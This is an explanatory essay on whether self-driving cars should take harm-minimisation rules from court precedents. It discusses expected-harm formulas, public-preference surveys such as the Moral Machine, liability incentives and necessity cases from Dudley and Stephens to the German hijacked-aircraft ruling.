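# Using past court judgements to decide how autonomous machines should minimise harm

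## What would it mean for a machine to take its harm rules from court judgements?

An autonomous machine selects its own actions without a person directing each one. Self-driving cars are the best-known kind, and most of the literature is about them. These machines work among people, and occasionally every action available to one of them will risk hurting somebody, so its software must contain a rule for choosing. Several researchers have proposed taking that rule from the law, in particular from court judgements about people who injured others or who broke a rule to avoid injuring them.

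### Why a well-built car can still face a choice between harms

Goodall (2014) argued in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* that even a car with near-perfect sensors, almost no reaction time and no software or hardware failures can crash, and so may still have to choose between harms. If the car is stopped at a red light with queued vehicles on every side, it can do very little about a distracted truck driver coming up from behind. Goodall borrows a term from robotics, the inevitable collision state, for a position from which the machine will hit something whatever it does next. Planning software can try to keep out of such states, but only by making assumptions about how other people will behave, and drivers, pedestrians and cyclists do not always behave as the model predicts.

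Some of these crashes involve a moral choice. In Goodall's main example, a car is crossing a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus veers into its lane. The car can drive off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash but involves only its own occupants. It can hit the bus head-on, which causes a moderate crash for both vehicles. Or it can try to squeeze past on the right, which avoids a crash if the bus driver corrects in time but causes a severe one if the driver doesn't, which is more likely. A human driver would have a moment to react, but the car's software follows logic that a programmer wrote months or years earlier, so somebody has already decided, with time to think, who will bear the risk. IEEE Spectrum's *Can You Program Ethics Into a Self-Driving Car?* describes a hypothetical lawsuit in 2034, in which a pedestrian's family sues the manufacturer. Their lawyer asks the lead software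 designer why the car did not swerve across the centre line into an empty vehicle, a question that courts do not ask human drivers today.

The first of two serious objections comes from Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*. Braking and steering both use a tyre's limited grip, so a car that swerves hard brakes less, hits any obstacle at a higher speed, and is more likely to skid or spin. Its sensors can rarely establish that it would be better to hit whatever is to one side. Davnall concludes that when only one vehicle is involved, braking in a straight line is always the least risky option. This is a strong reason to make braking the default, and it would resolve many of the textbook dilemmas. It does not resolve Goodall's bridge, because the argument leaves out collisions with other moving vehicles, and Davnall concedes that a head-on collision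 with a truck is perhaps the hardest case.

In *The folly of trolleys*, Roff (2018) objects to comparing a self-driving car's choices to the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a bystander can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. The bystander makes one choice and knows the result, whereas a car makes a long sequence of choices on incomplete information, each of which only shifts the probabilities. That seems right, and it means that any usable rule must deal with chances of injury rather than certain deaths. But a rule is still needed because, as Roff points out, engineers must specify what counts as a good result before a learning system can learn to produce it.

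### What a minimal-harm rule has to contain

The obvious candidate is a minimal-harm rule, which tells a machine to choose the available action with the least expected harm, on some stated scale of harm. To apply it the software needs a list of options, the probability of each outcome under each option, and a number for how bad each outcome would be. Goodall gives a simple version:

f(X) = Σ s(x) · P(x | X)

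Here X is one option, x is a possible outcome of that option, P(x | X) is the probability of x if the car takes X, and s(x) is the severity of x. For each option, the software multiplies the severity of every outcome by its probability and adds up the results. It then takes the option with the smallest total.

Goodall thinks the hardest technical part is working out the options and their probabilities, and the hardest moral part is choosing the severity function. Money is the natural unit of severity, since insurers already put a price on damage, but using it produces ugly results. A car minimising cost would hit the cheaper of two vehicles. If injury were likely, it would hit a motorcyclist wearing a helmet rather than one without. Goodall left the scale for developers, lawyers, engineers and ethicists to agree on, and suggested the value-of-life estimates used in medicine as a possible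 starting point.

An invented case, the swerve example, shows how much depends on the scale. No real crash or data set lies behind its numbers. A pedestrian steps in front of a car carrying one passenger, too close for the car to stop. The car has three options:

| Option | Who is at risk | Possible harm | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | The pedestrian | Catastrophic injury | 60% |
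| Swerve right | A cyclist who was in no danger | Death | 20% |
| Swerve left into a barrier | The passenger | Moderate injury | 90% |

All other harms are zero. Davnall would doubt that any real car could obtain these figures, but the example takes them as given so that only the rule is in question.

Let C, D and M be the severities of a catastrophic injury, a death and a moderate injury. The expected harms are then 0.6C for braking, 0.2D for swerving right and 0.9M for swerving left. Swerving left into the barrier has the lowest expected harm if a moderate injury counts for less than two-thirds of a catastrophic one and less than two-ninths of a death. Most people's scales would probably meet both conditions. Without the barrier, the rule would steer the car towards the cyclist if a death counted for less than three times a catastrophic injury, and would keep it in its lane if a death counted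 for more. The formula does not determine what the ratio should be. It also leaves out the fact that the cyclist was in no danger until the car turned, which many people would think important. Court decisions might help with either problem, though different parts of the case record are relevant to each.

### What a precedent is

A precedent is a past court decision that later courts must follow or take into account in similar cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, most cases are disputes about the facts (who did what, when and to whom) and create no precedent. A court sets a precedent when it has to resolve a disagreement between the parties about the law.

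A typical judgement in such a case recites the facts, identifies the disputed question of law, reasons about it, rules on it and states which side won. The outcome is easy to enter in a database, but only the ground of the decision, which lawyers call the *ratio decidendi*, binds later courts. Other remarks are known as *obiter dicta* and are not binding. Judges very rarely label the ratio, so later readers have to reconstruct it and decide how general to make it. In the standard example, a woman fell ill after drinking from a bottle of ginger beer that contained a decomposing snail, and the court held the manufacturer liable although she had no contract with it. The ruling might cover drinks, everything people consume, or any article that could injure someone if carelessly made.

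The same difficulty comes up on the road. In *Leming v. Texas* (2016), the Court of Criminal Appeals of Texas explained that a driver commits no offence by leaving a lane when that is a prudent way to avoid a fallen branch or a cyclist who has strayed from the bike lane. D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022), in *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles*, assume that the same applies to pedestrians and other fallen objects. They are probably right, but a programmer who writes that assumption into a car goes further than the Texas judges did.

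Later judges may *distinguish* even a clear ruling, which means declining to follow it because the facts of their case differ in a way that matters. Their own narrower ruling must still be consistent with the earlier result. If they cannot distinguish a binding precedent, they must follow it even if they think it was wrong, unless they have the power to overrule it. In the common-law systems of England and the United States, a precedent is therefore part of the law because the court made it, which gives it an authority that a merely well-reasoned opinion lacks.

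Not every precedent binds every court. Vogenauer (2012), in *Precedent, Rule of*, explains that English courts must follow the decisions of higher courts, while the decisions of lower and foreign courts are only persuasive, meaning a judge may choose whether to give them weight. In the United States, each state sets much of its own driving law. *Leming* governs roads in Texas, and a court in Ohio may cite it but does not have to.

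It also matters whether a case was criminal or civil. In a criminal case, the state prosecutes someone and the court may impose punishment. In a civil case, one party sues another and the court may award damages, money the defendant must pay for a harm. One crash can lead to both. D'Amato and colleagues use Florida's criminal jury instructions for necessity, the defence that a harm was done to avoid a greater one, and California's civil instructions for negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. A developer who searches the cases for guidance on swerving will therefore find judges deciding whether to punish a driver or whether a driver must pay damages, and neither question is quite the same as what the driver ought to have done.

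"Civil law" is also the name of the legal tradition of continental Europe and many other countries, which rests on written codes and gives precedent less formal force. Vogenauer notes that the French and Austrian civil codes still contain provisions against giving past decisions binding effect, and that German law makes an express exception for the Federal Constitutional Court. Of the four countries in the Council of Europe's *Overview of the national mechanisms to ensure uniformity of judicial practice* (2022), which were France, Germany, Italy and Lithuania, only Lithuania had binding precedents. In practice, though, continental courts usually follow earlier decisions without any legal duty to do so. Liu (2023), in *The Emergence of Binding Precedent*, describes a long-standing claim that the two traditions are converging, as precedent gains weight in civil-law countries and common-law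 courts relax their own doctrine. Vogenauer also observes that civil-law systems have no settled method for working out which part of a decision counts as precedent, which may matter more to anyone hoping to program a car from the cases.

### Three ways from cases to a rule

The most developed approach is to extract a doctrine: people read the cases, state the legal principle they find there, and translate it into a constraint on the car's software. The software applies this constraint without using the cases themselves. D'Amato and colleagues do this with the duty of care, the legal obligation to take reasonable care not to injure particular other people. On their strict reading, a car may not breach the duty it owes to one road user in order to resolve a conflict with another. They express this as distances around the car. The "duty of care envelope" marks the smallest acceptable gap to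 other people and objects in the current conditions, and inside it is a "collision envelope" of roughly zero distance. If a pedestrian steps out and the oncoming lane is empty, the car may cross the double yellow line to avoid a collision, because this breaks a traffic rule but endangers nobody. If another vehicle is coming, the car must stay in its lane and brake as hard as it can.

In the swerve example this rule forbids swerving right, since the cyclist had no part in the original conflict. It appears to forbid hitting the barrier as well, because D'Amato and colleagues say that a car will not deliberately create one collision to escape another, and they count any collision as a harm regardless of severity. The car would therefore brake in its lane, leaving the pedestrian with a 60% chance of catastrophic injury, whereas a minimal-harm rule would send it into the barrier. So a rule taken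 from the law need not minimise harm. D'Amato and colleagues find nothing in the traffic code or in appeal decisions that obliges a driver to consider the overall social effect of a crash. Santoni de Sio (2017) also works from legal doctrine, but starts with necessity and asks what its limits, such as the ban on intentional killing outside self-defence, would mean for programming a car in an emergency.

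A different approach is to have the machine compare each new situation with decided cases. The program stores each case as an outcome and a list of factors, which are features that count for one side or the other. It then finds the relevant decisions and reaches the result that fits them best. In the swerve example, the factors might include that the cyclist was in no danger and that the pedestrian stepped out without warning. This approach doesn't require a general rule, but someone must choose the factors, and that choice can decide the answer. It is also unclear, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, why the similarity of two situations should be a reason to treat them alike.

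The remaining approach is statistical and mostly sets aside the judges' reasoning. Courts have awarded money for many types of injury. A researcher could estimate the typical award for each type, treat the ratios between awards as ratios of severity, and use them for s(x) in Goodall's formula. This assumes that what courts compensate is what ought to count as harm. In the swerve example, the awards would supply C, D and M, and so determine whether a death counts for three times as much as a catastrophic injury. This approach suits a minimal-harm rule better than the others do. It is also the furthest from precedent in the strict sense, because an award for one person's broken leg seldom settles a point of law. Nobody appears to have published a finished scale of this kind for a vehicle.

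All of these are research proposals. D'Amato and colleagues offer requirements for planning software and worked scenarios, but no trial of a car that follows them, and Goodall calls his own scheme theoretical. Mobileye, Nvidia and Motional have published methods for building basic duties from the vehicle code into planning software, but the code is legislation, and a car can obey it without using court judgements. None of these papers documents a vehicle in service that chooses between harms by doctrine, comparison with cases or a scale of awards. The papers do not rule out that a manufacturer does this without disclosing it.

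## Why use courts rather than moral theory or public opinion?

The case for taking harm rules from courts rests mostly on a comparison with the alternatives. Set out in full, it has four premises:

- Moral theories give conflicting answers about whom a machine should put at risk.
- Members of the public disagree too, and some of their preferences would breach other people's rights.
- Courts have settled real disputes about injuries, and judges give their reasons in public.
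- Courts will judge the manufacturers of these machines anyway, whatever rule the machines follow.

All of these are at least partly true, but they support different conclusions. Some are stronger arguments for using law in general than for using court judgements.

### Disagreement among moral theories

*Amoral Machines* (Casey, 2017) cites a 2009 survey in which David Bourget and David Chalmers asked professional philosophers about the trolley problem. Of those polled, 68% would divert the trolley, 8% would not, and the rest did not commit to either answer. This is less disagreement than people often suppose, and the greater difficulty is that philosophers who agree about a case often disagree about the reason. Many think that a bystander may divert the trolley but may not push a man off a footbridge to stop it, although each act kills one person to save five. *Enter Technico* (Hölzer, 2025)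 points out that no explanation of these two judgements has won general acceptance, and that Judith Jarvis Thomson, who named the trolley problem, eventually gave up the view that the bystander may divert it. A programmer needs the explanation more than the judgements themselves, because a car will meet situations that resemble neither case.

The theories also have different implications for the swerve example. Utilitarianism, which judges an action by its total consequences, would probably require the car to hit the barrier. A theory that forbids redirecting harm onto someone else would require it to stay in its lane.

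But a developer who turns to the law still faces this choice. Under D'Amato and colleagues' reading of the duty of care, the car also stays in its lane, while a scale of harm based on court awards would probably send it into the barrier. The law does have a recognised way to settle such disagreements, because an appeal court can overrule a trial judge. Moral philosophy has no equivalent authority. If road users need to know in advance how cars will behave, that counts in the law's favour even when the ruling is not obviously the best one.

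### What people choose when asked

The main alternative to past court judgements is data on public preferences. The largest collection comes from the Moral Machine, a website that researchers opened in June 2016. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions from visitors in 233 countries, dependencies and territories. The researchers asked the public largely because citizens who reject the rules that ethicists choose would not buy self-driving cars or tolerate them on the roads.

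Each visitor saw a car that was about to crash and chose whether it would stay on course, killing one group of characters, or swerve, killing another. A session contained 13 dilemmas, which varied nine factors: whether the characters were humans or pets, passengers or pedestrians, many or few, male or female, young or old, fit or unfit, of high or low status, and crossing legally or illegally, and whether the car had to swerve to spare them. The researchers estimated the effect of each factor separately, averaging over the others. Young characters, for instance, were 49 percentage points more likely to survive than old ones. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Visitors had only a weak preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers, or for letting the car stay on course.

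The public disagreed somewhat, but far from completely. Among the nearly half a million visitors who filled in a survey about themselves, no preference reversed direction with age, education, gender, income, politics or religion. Countries differed more, mainly in how strong each preference was. Awad and colleagues sorted 130 countries into three clusters. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the cluster that includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia than in the one that includes Latin America and France. People in poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally. These differences of degree matter for a minimal-harm rule because it needs ratios of severity as well as a ranking.

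A more serious problem is that people's answers depend on how the question is asked. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain about general policies, one factor at a time. Among those who had to say which group the car should kill, 87.7% chose to save women over men. The others could also answer that the car should treat men and women equally, and 97.9% of them did. In a further study, 89.9% of 993 Americans preferred a car that ignored age, gender and status to one that took them into account.

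Replying to Bigman and Gray's comment, the Moral Machine team objected that the equal-treatment answer was the only one that did not mention killing. A car that treats children and the elderly equally also kills them indiscriminately, and fewer people might have chosen it under that description. When Bigman and Gray used more neutral wording in their second study, the share choosing equality fell by at least 16 percentage points on half of the questions. The team also had data from 585,531 visitors who could set a slider for each factor, with equal treatment at the midpoint. These visitors most often chose the midpoint for gender, fitness and social status, but still favoured the young, the law-abiding and the larger group. So equality is popular for some factors under both methods, while the evidence on age is mixed.

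Awad and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their data. Visitors to the website chose to take part, so they do not represent their countries. The scenarios also assumed that the car knew exactly who everybody was and who would die, which no vehicle will know. None of the website's scenarios resembles the swerve example, with its 60% and 20% risks.

### The objections from human rights and tort law

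A majority can prefer something that it has no right to impose. Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects everyone's right to life, and Article 14 forbids discrimination in the enjoyment of Convention rights on grounds such as sex, property, birth or other status. A state that told manufacturers to spare the young would be protecting old people's lives less, however many voters approved. In 2017, an ethics commission set up by the German government reached a similar position in its Rule 9, which prohibits any distinction between victims by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that this rule clashes with their results on age, and do not claim that policymakers should simply follow the majority.

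Tort law, the part of civil law under which injured people claim damages, gives another reason not to rely on public opinion. In a negligence case, the court compares the defendant's conduct with that of a reasonable person. The UK Supreme Court explained in *Healthcare at Home v Common Services Agency* that the reasonable person is a legal standard, so a party cannot prove what that person would have done by calling ordinary people as witnesses. If a car killed a child because its manufacturer had followed a poll, the poll would probably be a poor defence in an English court, even if it had collected forty million answers.

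The objection from rights is strong against rules that sort victims by sex, status or age, but it does not apply to the preference for saving more people. Rule 9 itself allows that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. Rule 9 also does not rule out any option in the swerve example as discriminatory, because the car has no information about anyone's age or status. A more useful part of Rule 9 forbids people who create the risks of traffic from sacrificing people who are not involved, which would protect the cyclist.

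The tort objection establishes less, because it shows only that a survey is weak evidence of what the law requires. The law could still require the wrong thing, so the objection gives someone who already doubted the courts no reason to trust them.

### Combining public opinion with moral theory

Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair defend a role for public opinion in their 2025 book *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, which Hölzer reviews. They reject both the idea that morality is whatever most people believe and the idea that philosophers can find it alone. They adapt a method called collective reflective equilibrium in practice, under which a policy has more support the better it fits both public preferences and the main moral theories. Researchers first try to remove bias from the preferences, for instance by giving people the option of equal treatment. If the result is still unclear,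 they use human rights as the tiebreaker.

Paulo and Kirchmair use age as their worked example. Moral Machine visitors favoured the young, but 61.1% of the participants in one of Bigman and Gray's studies wanted cars to ignore age. Moral theories also disagree. A utilitarian would count the extra years a young person is likely to live, while a follower of Kant would refuse to distinguish between victims by personal features. Most jurisdictions ban age discrimination in some form, so Paulo and Kirchmair conclude that cars should ignore age.

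They regard the preference for saving the larger group as perhaps their most important finding. According to them, 81.6% of participants chose to save more lives even when they could choose equal treatment, and only 17.9% chose equality. Hölzer believes that they have reversed these figures, and cites a supplementary table from Bigman and Gray's second study. If he is right, the book loses a central part of its evidence. The published exchange suggests that either he or the table is wrong. According to the Moral Machine team's reply, many versus few was the only question in the first study on which equality was not the most common answer. Bigman and Gray report that only the result for lawfulness changed substantially in the second study. A shift from a majority for saving more lives to 81.6% for equality would surely have been a substantial change.

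A better objection to the method, from Hölzer, is that Paulo and Kirchmair do not explain how much weight public preferences should have against moral theories. Human rights may also rule out some policies without determining which of the rest to choose. In the swerve example, they would allow both braking and hitting the barrier. Courts would still have a role under this proposal, because somebody has to decide what a ban on discrimination covers, but the law would then be setting limits on a rule that comes from outside it.

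### Training a car on human judgements

A developer could skip the surveys and train the software directly on people's judgements. Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *The Ethical Decision Head*, tried this with a component that takes over when braking can't prevent a crash and either keeps the car on course or swerves left or right. The team wrote 200 scenarios and used 160 for training and 40 for testing. For each scenario they recorded the action that would injure the fewest pedestrians, which they called the utilitarian answer.

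Two college-age raters with no training in ethics then compared pairs of actions and picked the more ethical one. From these choices the team trained a reward model, a program that gives each action a score R. The model assumes that a rater prefers action A to action B with probability

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

If the scores are equal, the probability is one half, and it rises towards one as A's score increases relative to the other. The driving software learned by trial and error to earn a high reward, weighted 70% on this score and 30% on basic safety constraints.

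With human feedback, the software chose the utilitarian answer in 17 of 40 test scenarios (42.5%). When Mbrice and colleagues removed the feedback and trained on the built-in reward alone, accuracy peaked at 90.3%. They conclude that the raters had rewarded self-sacrifice and inaction over saving the most people, and that the software had faithfully learned this preference.

That conclusion goes well beyond the evidence. The software trained on feedback never swerved left, although left was the utilitarian answer in half the scenarios. A moral preference for self-sacrifice would not explain an aversion to one side of the road, but a faulty reward model might, and the team's training curves show the reward model overfitting to noise in the ratings. A program that always swerved left would have scored 50% over the whole set. The 90.3% figure does not correspond to a whole number of the 40 test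 scenarios, so it probably comes from a different measurement. With only two raters, as the team concedes, the experiment cannot show what people in general prefer. At most, it shows that software trained on human approval may follow neither a stated theory nor the preferences of the people who trained it.

### What a reasoned judgement adds

A judge deciding whether a driver must pay for an injury hears evidence about a real crash, listens to lawyers for both sides and, in a disputed case, has to explain the decision. Other people can then examine the explanation, and a higher court can reject it. Visitors to the Moral Machine just clicked on an outcome. Statistical analysis of those clicks can estimate how much each of the nine factors mattered on average, but a judge's reasons are more useful for programming when they include a consideration that the researchers left out, such as whether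 the cyclist was in danger before the car turned.

Relying on courts is difficult because they have seldom had to decide how a car should minimise harm. The best-known English decision on killing one person to save others, *R v Dudley and Stephens*, concerned shipwrecked sailors. Courts can also settle a dispute wrongly.

Courts are also not the only public bodies that settle such questions. Casey's best example of people accepting a legal answer to a moral question is the speed limit. Every extra mile per hour puts lives at risk, yet nobody expects Tesla to use moral philosophy to work out the right speed for each road. But speed limits come from legislation or regulation, not precedent. So do the United Nations rules on automated lane-keeping systems, which Hölzer cites in arguing that cars should brake by default. (He works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz, though he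 wrote the review as a doctoral candidate.) Those rules allow a car to swerve only if this is at least as safe as braking for its occupants and other road users, does not cause a collision with another vehicle or road user, and does not force another vehicle to brake unmanageably hard. In the swerve example, they would forbid hitting the cyclist, and probably the barrier too, since the passenger is safer if the car brakes. Developers have less need of case law where rules like these exist. Courts are most useful for situations that the rules do not cover, where judges can still apply a broad standard such as reasonable care.

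### If courts will judge the manufacturers anyway

Casey thinks most of the debate about moral machines misses how companies behave. He starts from an 1897 essay by the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who advised anyone wanting to understand the law to look at it as a "bad man" would. This man cares nothing for ethical rules but wants to avoid going to prison or having to pay money. Casey predicts that profit-seeking firms will likewise design their machines to minimise the liability they expect to face.

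In his example, five teenagers chase a ball into the road in front of a self-driving car. The car can hit them, or swerve so sharply that it overturns and injures its passenger. Under strict liability, the firm pays for any harm its car does, whoever was at fault. One payout is cheaper than five, so the car swerves. Under contributory negligence, the firm owes nothing to victims whose own carelessness helped cause the accident. Hitting the teenagers then costs it nothing, so the car does not swerve. The firm's best choice therefore depends on the liability rule, even though the two situations are morally identical.

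The same thing happens in the swerve example. In Goodall's formula the severity of each outcome becomes the amount the firm expects to pay, so let C, D and M now stand for payouts. Suppose that the pedestrian stepped out carelessly and that nobody else was at fault:

| Liability rule | Brake in lane | Swerve right | Swerve left |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm pays for all harm | 0.6C | 0.2D | 0.9M |
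| The firm pays a careless pedestrian nothing | 0 | 0.2D | 0.9M |
| The firm pays half, because the pedestrian was half to blame | 0.3C | 0.2D | 0.9M |

The danger to the pedestrian is the same in every row, but the firm's cheapest option depends on how much it has to pay. If it pays for everything, the barrier is cheapest on most plausible scales. If it pays half, the barrier is cheapest only when a moderate injury costs less than a third as much as a catastrophic one and less than two-ninths as much as a death. If it owes the pedestrian nothing, braking is always cheapest.

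Casey's evidence for the prediction is thin. He mentions that Tesla's driver-assistance system keeps closely to the posted speed limit, but a company that simply obeyed the law would do the same. He also describes an episode that counts against the prediction, in which a company responded to public pressure without any court ruling. In October 2016 a Mercedes-Benz executive implied that the company's cars would protect their occupants even at the cost of pedestrians' lives. Within days of press criticism, the company insisted that it aimed for the highest possible safety for all road users. Casey accepts that bad publicity, insurance and legal uncertainty complicate the calculation, but he thinks they will make firms' behaviour more nuanced without making it more ethical.

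Even if the prediction is right, it gives no reason to think the resulting rule is good, and Casey doesn't claim that it does. He calls these machines amoral, and wants citizens to change the law until the worst robot has as much reason to behave well as the best. To do that, citizens would need an idea of good behaviour that didn't come from existing law. His argument is stronger as a point about feasibility, since a firm is unlikely to adopt even an admirable rule if it exposes the firm to ruinous claims.

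Following the courts is also different from minimising what they will make you pay, because only the first bases the car's rule on what judges actually decided. A car that follows the duty of care does not swerve into a cyclist, because that would breach a duty owed to him. A car that minimises liability treats the breach as a cost, and would hit him if his family seemed unlikely to sue.

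## What have courts decided about harming one person to spare another?

Courts have seldom had to decide whether someone may harm one person to spare another. The leading cases concern lifeboats, conjoined twins, ships in storms, a taxi driver held at gunpoint and a law on shooting down hijacked aircraft. Most depend on the defence of necessity. In some, the judges rejected the choice that a minimal-harm rule would make. In others, the facts are so unlike a car crash that two careful programmers could draw opposite rules from the same decision.

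### Justification and excuse

A defendant can escape punishment because the act was justified or because it was excused. A justified act was permissible, as when somebody kills an attacker in self-defence. An excused act was wrong, but the court does not blame the person for it, as when a bank clerk hands over the bank's money at gunpoint. Both defendants go free, so the two cases would look the same in a database of outcomes. The difference matters to a programmer because other people may copy a justified act but should avoid an excused one if they can.

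In *Killing by Autonomous Vehicles and the Legal Doctrine of Necessity*, Santoni de Sio (2017) writes that judges have treated necessity sometimes as an excuse and sometimes as a justification. His example of an excuse comes from the sinking of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, when passengers forced a man off a rope ladder because he was blocking their escape. That excuse covers people who act under terrible pressure, so it would not help a programmer writing crash software. But lawyers also apply necessity to a doctor who weighs up treatment for a patient unable to consent, and that doctor may be calm. Necessity can therefore sometimes justify a planned harm.

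If an act is justified, bystanders may help with it and nobody may lawfully use force to stop it. The legal scholar George Christie used this consequence to argue against the idea that people may always choose the lesser evil. If a car were justified in swerving into a cyclist to save two pedestrians, the cyclist's brother, driving alongside, would have no right to block it. A committed utilitarian could accept this, but most people would probably think the brother was entitled to protect the cyclist.

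### Killing one person to save others

In July 1884 the crew of a wrecked English yacht were adrift in an open boat with nothing to eat. Thomas Dudley and Edwin Stephens killed the weakest of them, a boy called Richard Parker, and they and a third man ate his body to survive until a ship rescued them. The jury found that the men would probably have died otherwise, and that the boy would probably have died first. A rule of minimising harm would therefore have favoured the killing, because it meant one death instead of a probable four. In *The Queen v. Dudley and Stephens* (1884), the England and Wales High Court held that the killing was murder. A private person could kill to save his own life only in self-defence, and the boy had threatened nobody. The Crown later reduced the death sentences to six months in prison as an act of mercy, which did not change the rule.

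Lord Coleridge, who delivered the judgement, gave several reasons, not all of which apply equally well to software. He asked, "By what measure is the comparative value of lives to be measured?" That is a strong objection to a severity scale that ranks people by strength or intellect, but a weaker one to a scale that counts every life the same. He also objected that the person who stood to benefit from the killing would decide whether it was necessary. This objection would apply to a car owner who chose a setting that always protected passengers, but it has much less force against a legislature, or an engineer who will never ride in the car.

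The judgement in *R v Dudley and Stephens* is narrower than Santoni de Sio's reading, which is that nobody may take an innocent life under any circumstances. Lord Coleridge expressly excluded war, and the defendants had deliberately killed a boy so that they could survive by eating him. A car that swerves to avoid a pedestrian and hits a cyclist did not need to hit the cyclist to spare the pedestrian. An English jury may find that a defendant intended a death if he foresaw it as virtually certain, but a 20% risk is far below that. The case gives a machine a firm rule against killing someone as a means of rescuing others, but much less guidance on moving a risk from one person to another. Somebody who programmed a car to move a risk in this way could still face a charge of manslaughter.

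In *United States v. Holmes* (1842), a jury in Pennsylvania convicted Holmes, a sailor, of manslaughter after the crew of an overloaded, leaking lifeboat threw 14 passengers into the sea to keep it afloat. Justice Baldwin had told the jurors that the people in the boat were not in equal positions. The crew could keep enough sailors to navigate, but any other sailors had no right to save themselves at the passengers' expense, because passengers entrust their safety to the people who carry them. He suggested that drawing lots among people who were in equal positions might have supported a defence of necessity.

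A robot bus built on this reasoning could not sacrifice its passengers to protect an employee on board. The reasoning is less helpful when the danger is to somebody outside the vehicle. As Santoni de Sio notes, everyone in the lifeboat was either crew or passenger, whereas a car can injure a stranger who has no contract with anybody. The manufacturer has a duty to protect its customer and a duty not to injure the stranger, and *Holmes* does not determine which prevails. The remark about drawing lots is also weak authority, because nobody in the lifeboat had drawn any. The England and Wales High Court later agreed with the result in *Holmes* but called this part of the reasoning "somewhat strange".

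More than a century later, an English court did approve an operation that would certainly kill one person to save another. *Re A* (2000) concerned conjoined twins, Gracie and Rosie Attard, who were both being kept alive by Gracie's body. Doctors expected both to die before they were six months old without surgery. The operation would kill Rosie but give Gracie a 94% chance of survival. The Court of Appeal allowed it, but the three judges gave different reasons. Lord Justice Brooke relied on necessity, Lord Justice Ward compared the operation to self-defence, and Lord Justice Walker reasoned that the surgeons would not be acting for the purpose of killing Rosie. To identify the ratio, a reader has to choose between these explanations or combine them.

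*Re A* is the closest of the killing cases to a programmer's position, because the doctors asked what they could do before acting. Santoni de Sio draws three conditions from it. The person who dies must be the one whose condition is preventing the other's survival, that person must be certain to die soon in any case, and a public authority must approve the decision. A car can't apply to a court in the second before a crash, though a regulator could approve its rule in advance. The first two conditions would almost never be met on a road. The cyclist in the swerve example, for instance, is neither dying nor preventing anyone from surviving.

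American law allows somewhat more room for counting lives. The Model Penal Code, a template many states have borrowed from, contains a general defence for someone who breaks the law to avoid a greater evil. According to Santoni de Sio, the official commentary shows that the drafters did not mean to exclude cases of intentional killing. He adds that reading the defence as a simple comparison of totals remains unpopular among lawyers. The code has legal force only where a state has enacted it, so a manufacturer could not rely on it across the country.

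### Damaging property to protect people

Judges have been much more willing to let people use or damage someone else's property in an emergency than to let them harm another person. In *Ploof v. Putnam* (1908), a family caught in a violent storm while sailing on Lake Champlain tied their boat to a private dock. The dock owner's servant untied it, and the storm drove it ashore, wrecking the boat and injuring the family. The Supreme Court of Vermont allowed their claim to proceed because necessity had given them a right to use the dock. The owner therefore had no right to treat them as trespassers and push them back into danger.

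In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), the Supreme Court of Minnesota made a shipowner pay $500 for damage to a dock, even though it accepted that the ship's crew had acted prudently. The steamship had finished unloading in Duluth when a storm made it too dangerous to leave. The crew kept it tied to the dock, replacing the ropes as they wore through, and the waves repeatedly threw it against the dock. The court held the shipowner liable because the crew had deliberately saved the ship at the dock owner's expense. If the storm had thrown a disabled ship against the dock, the shipowner would have owed nothing.

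Under these cases, a machine could damage property to keep people safe, but its owner or manufacturer would still have to pay for the damage. That duty to pay is not fully settled. In *Ruiz v. Forman* (1974), the court did not hold a lorry driver liable for damaging the claimant's property while avoiding a collision with another vehicle. Christie argued that a person who damages property to save a life should never have to pay, in case the fear of a bill discourages the rescue. That concern applies to manufacturers as well. A firm of the kind Casey describes, which minimises its expected liability, might program its cars to hit a careless pedestrian rather than a fence if it had to pay only for the fence.

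The courts in *Ploof* and *Vincent* allowed harm to docks, and their rulings do not extend to injuring people. A car that hits a crash barrier to avoid a pedestrian is on firm legal ground in damaging the barrier, but these cases do not cover injury to its passenger.

### Sudden emergencies

The best-known emergency case about a motor vehicle is *Cordas v. Peerless Transportation Co.* (1941). A robber fleeing his victim got into a New York taxi and ordered the driver at gunpoint to drive. The driver set off, braked suddenly and jumped out. The empty cab rolled onto the pavement and injured a mother and her two children, who sued the taxi company. The judge dismissed the claim, reasoning that the law does not expect someone in a sudden emergency to show the judgement of a person with time to think.

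The judge in *Cordas* was deciding whether a frightened driver had been careless, and never suggested that he had made the best choice available. A programmer who looked only at the outcome would draw the absurd rule that a driver may abandon a moving vehicle and leave pedestrians in danger. The emergency doctrine adjusts the standard of reasonable care to the circumstances, but it is doubtful whether its allowance for panic should cover software. The doctrine also does not usually help a driver whose own carelessness created the emergency, so a car that had been following too closely would probably lose its protection anyway. *Cordas* also came from a low-ranking city court, whose decisions bind almost nobody.

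### The hijacked aircraft

After the attacks of September 2001, Germany passed a law that let the armed forces shoot down a hijacked plane if the hijackers were about to use it against people on the ground. The Federal Constitutional Court struck the provision down in February 2006. The judges held that the state would be treating innocent passengers and crew as mere objects by killing them to save others, which violated human dignity and the right to life. They rejected the argument that the people on board would soon die anyway, because the constitution protects a life regardless of how long it is likely to last. This reasoning conflicts with *Re A*, in which Rosie's short life expectancy was part of the case for operating.

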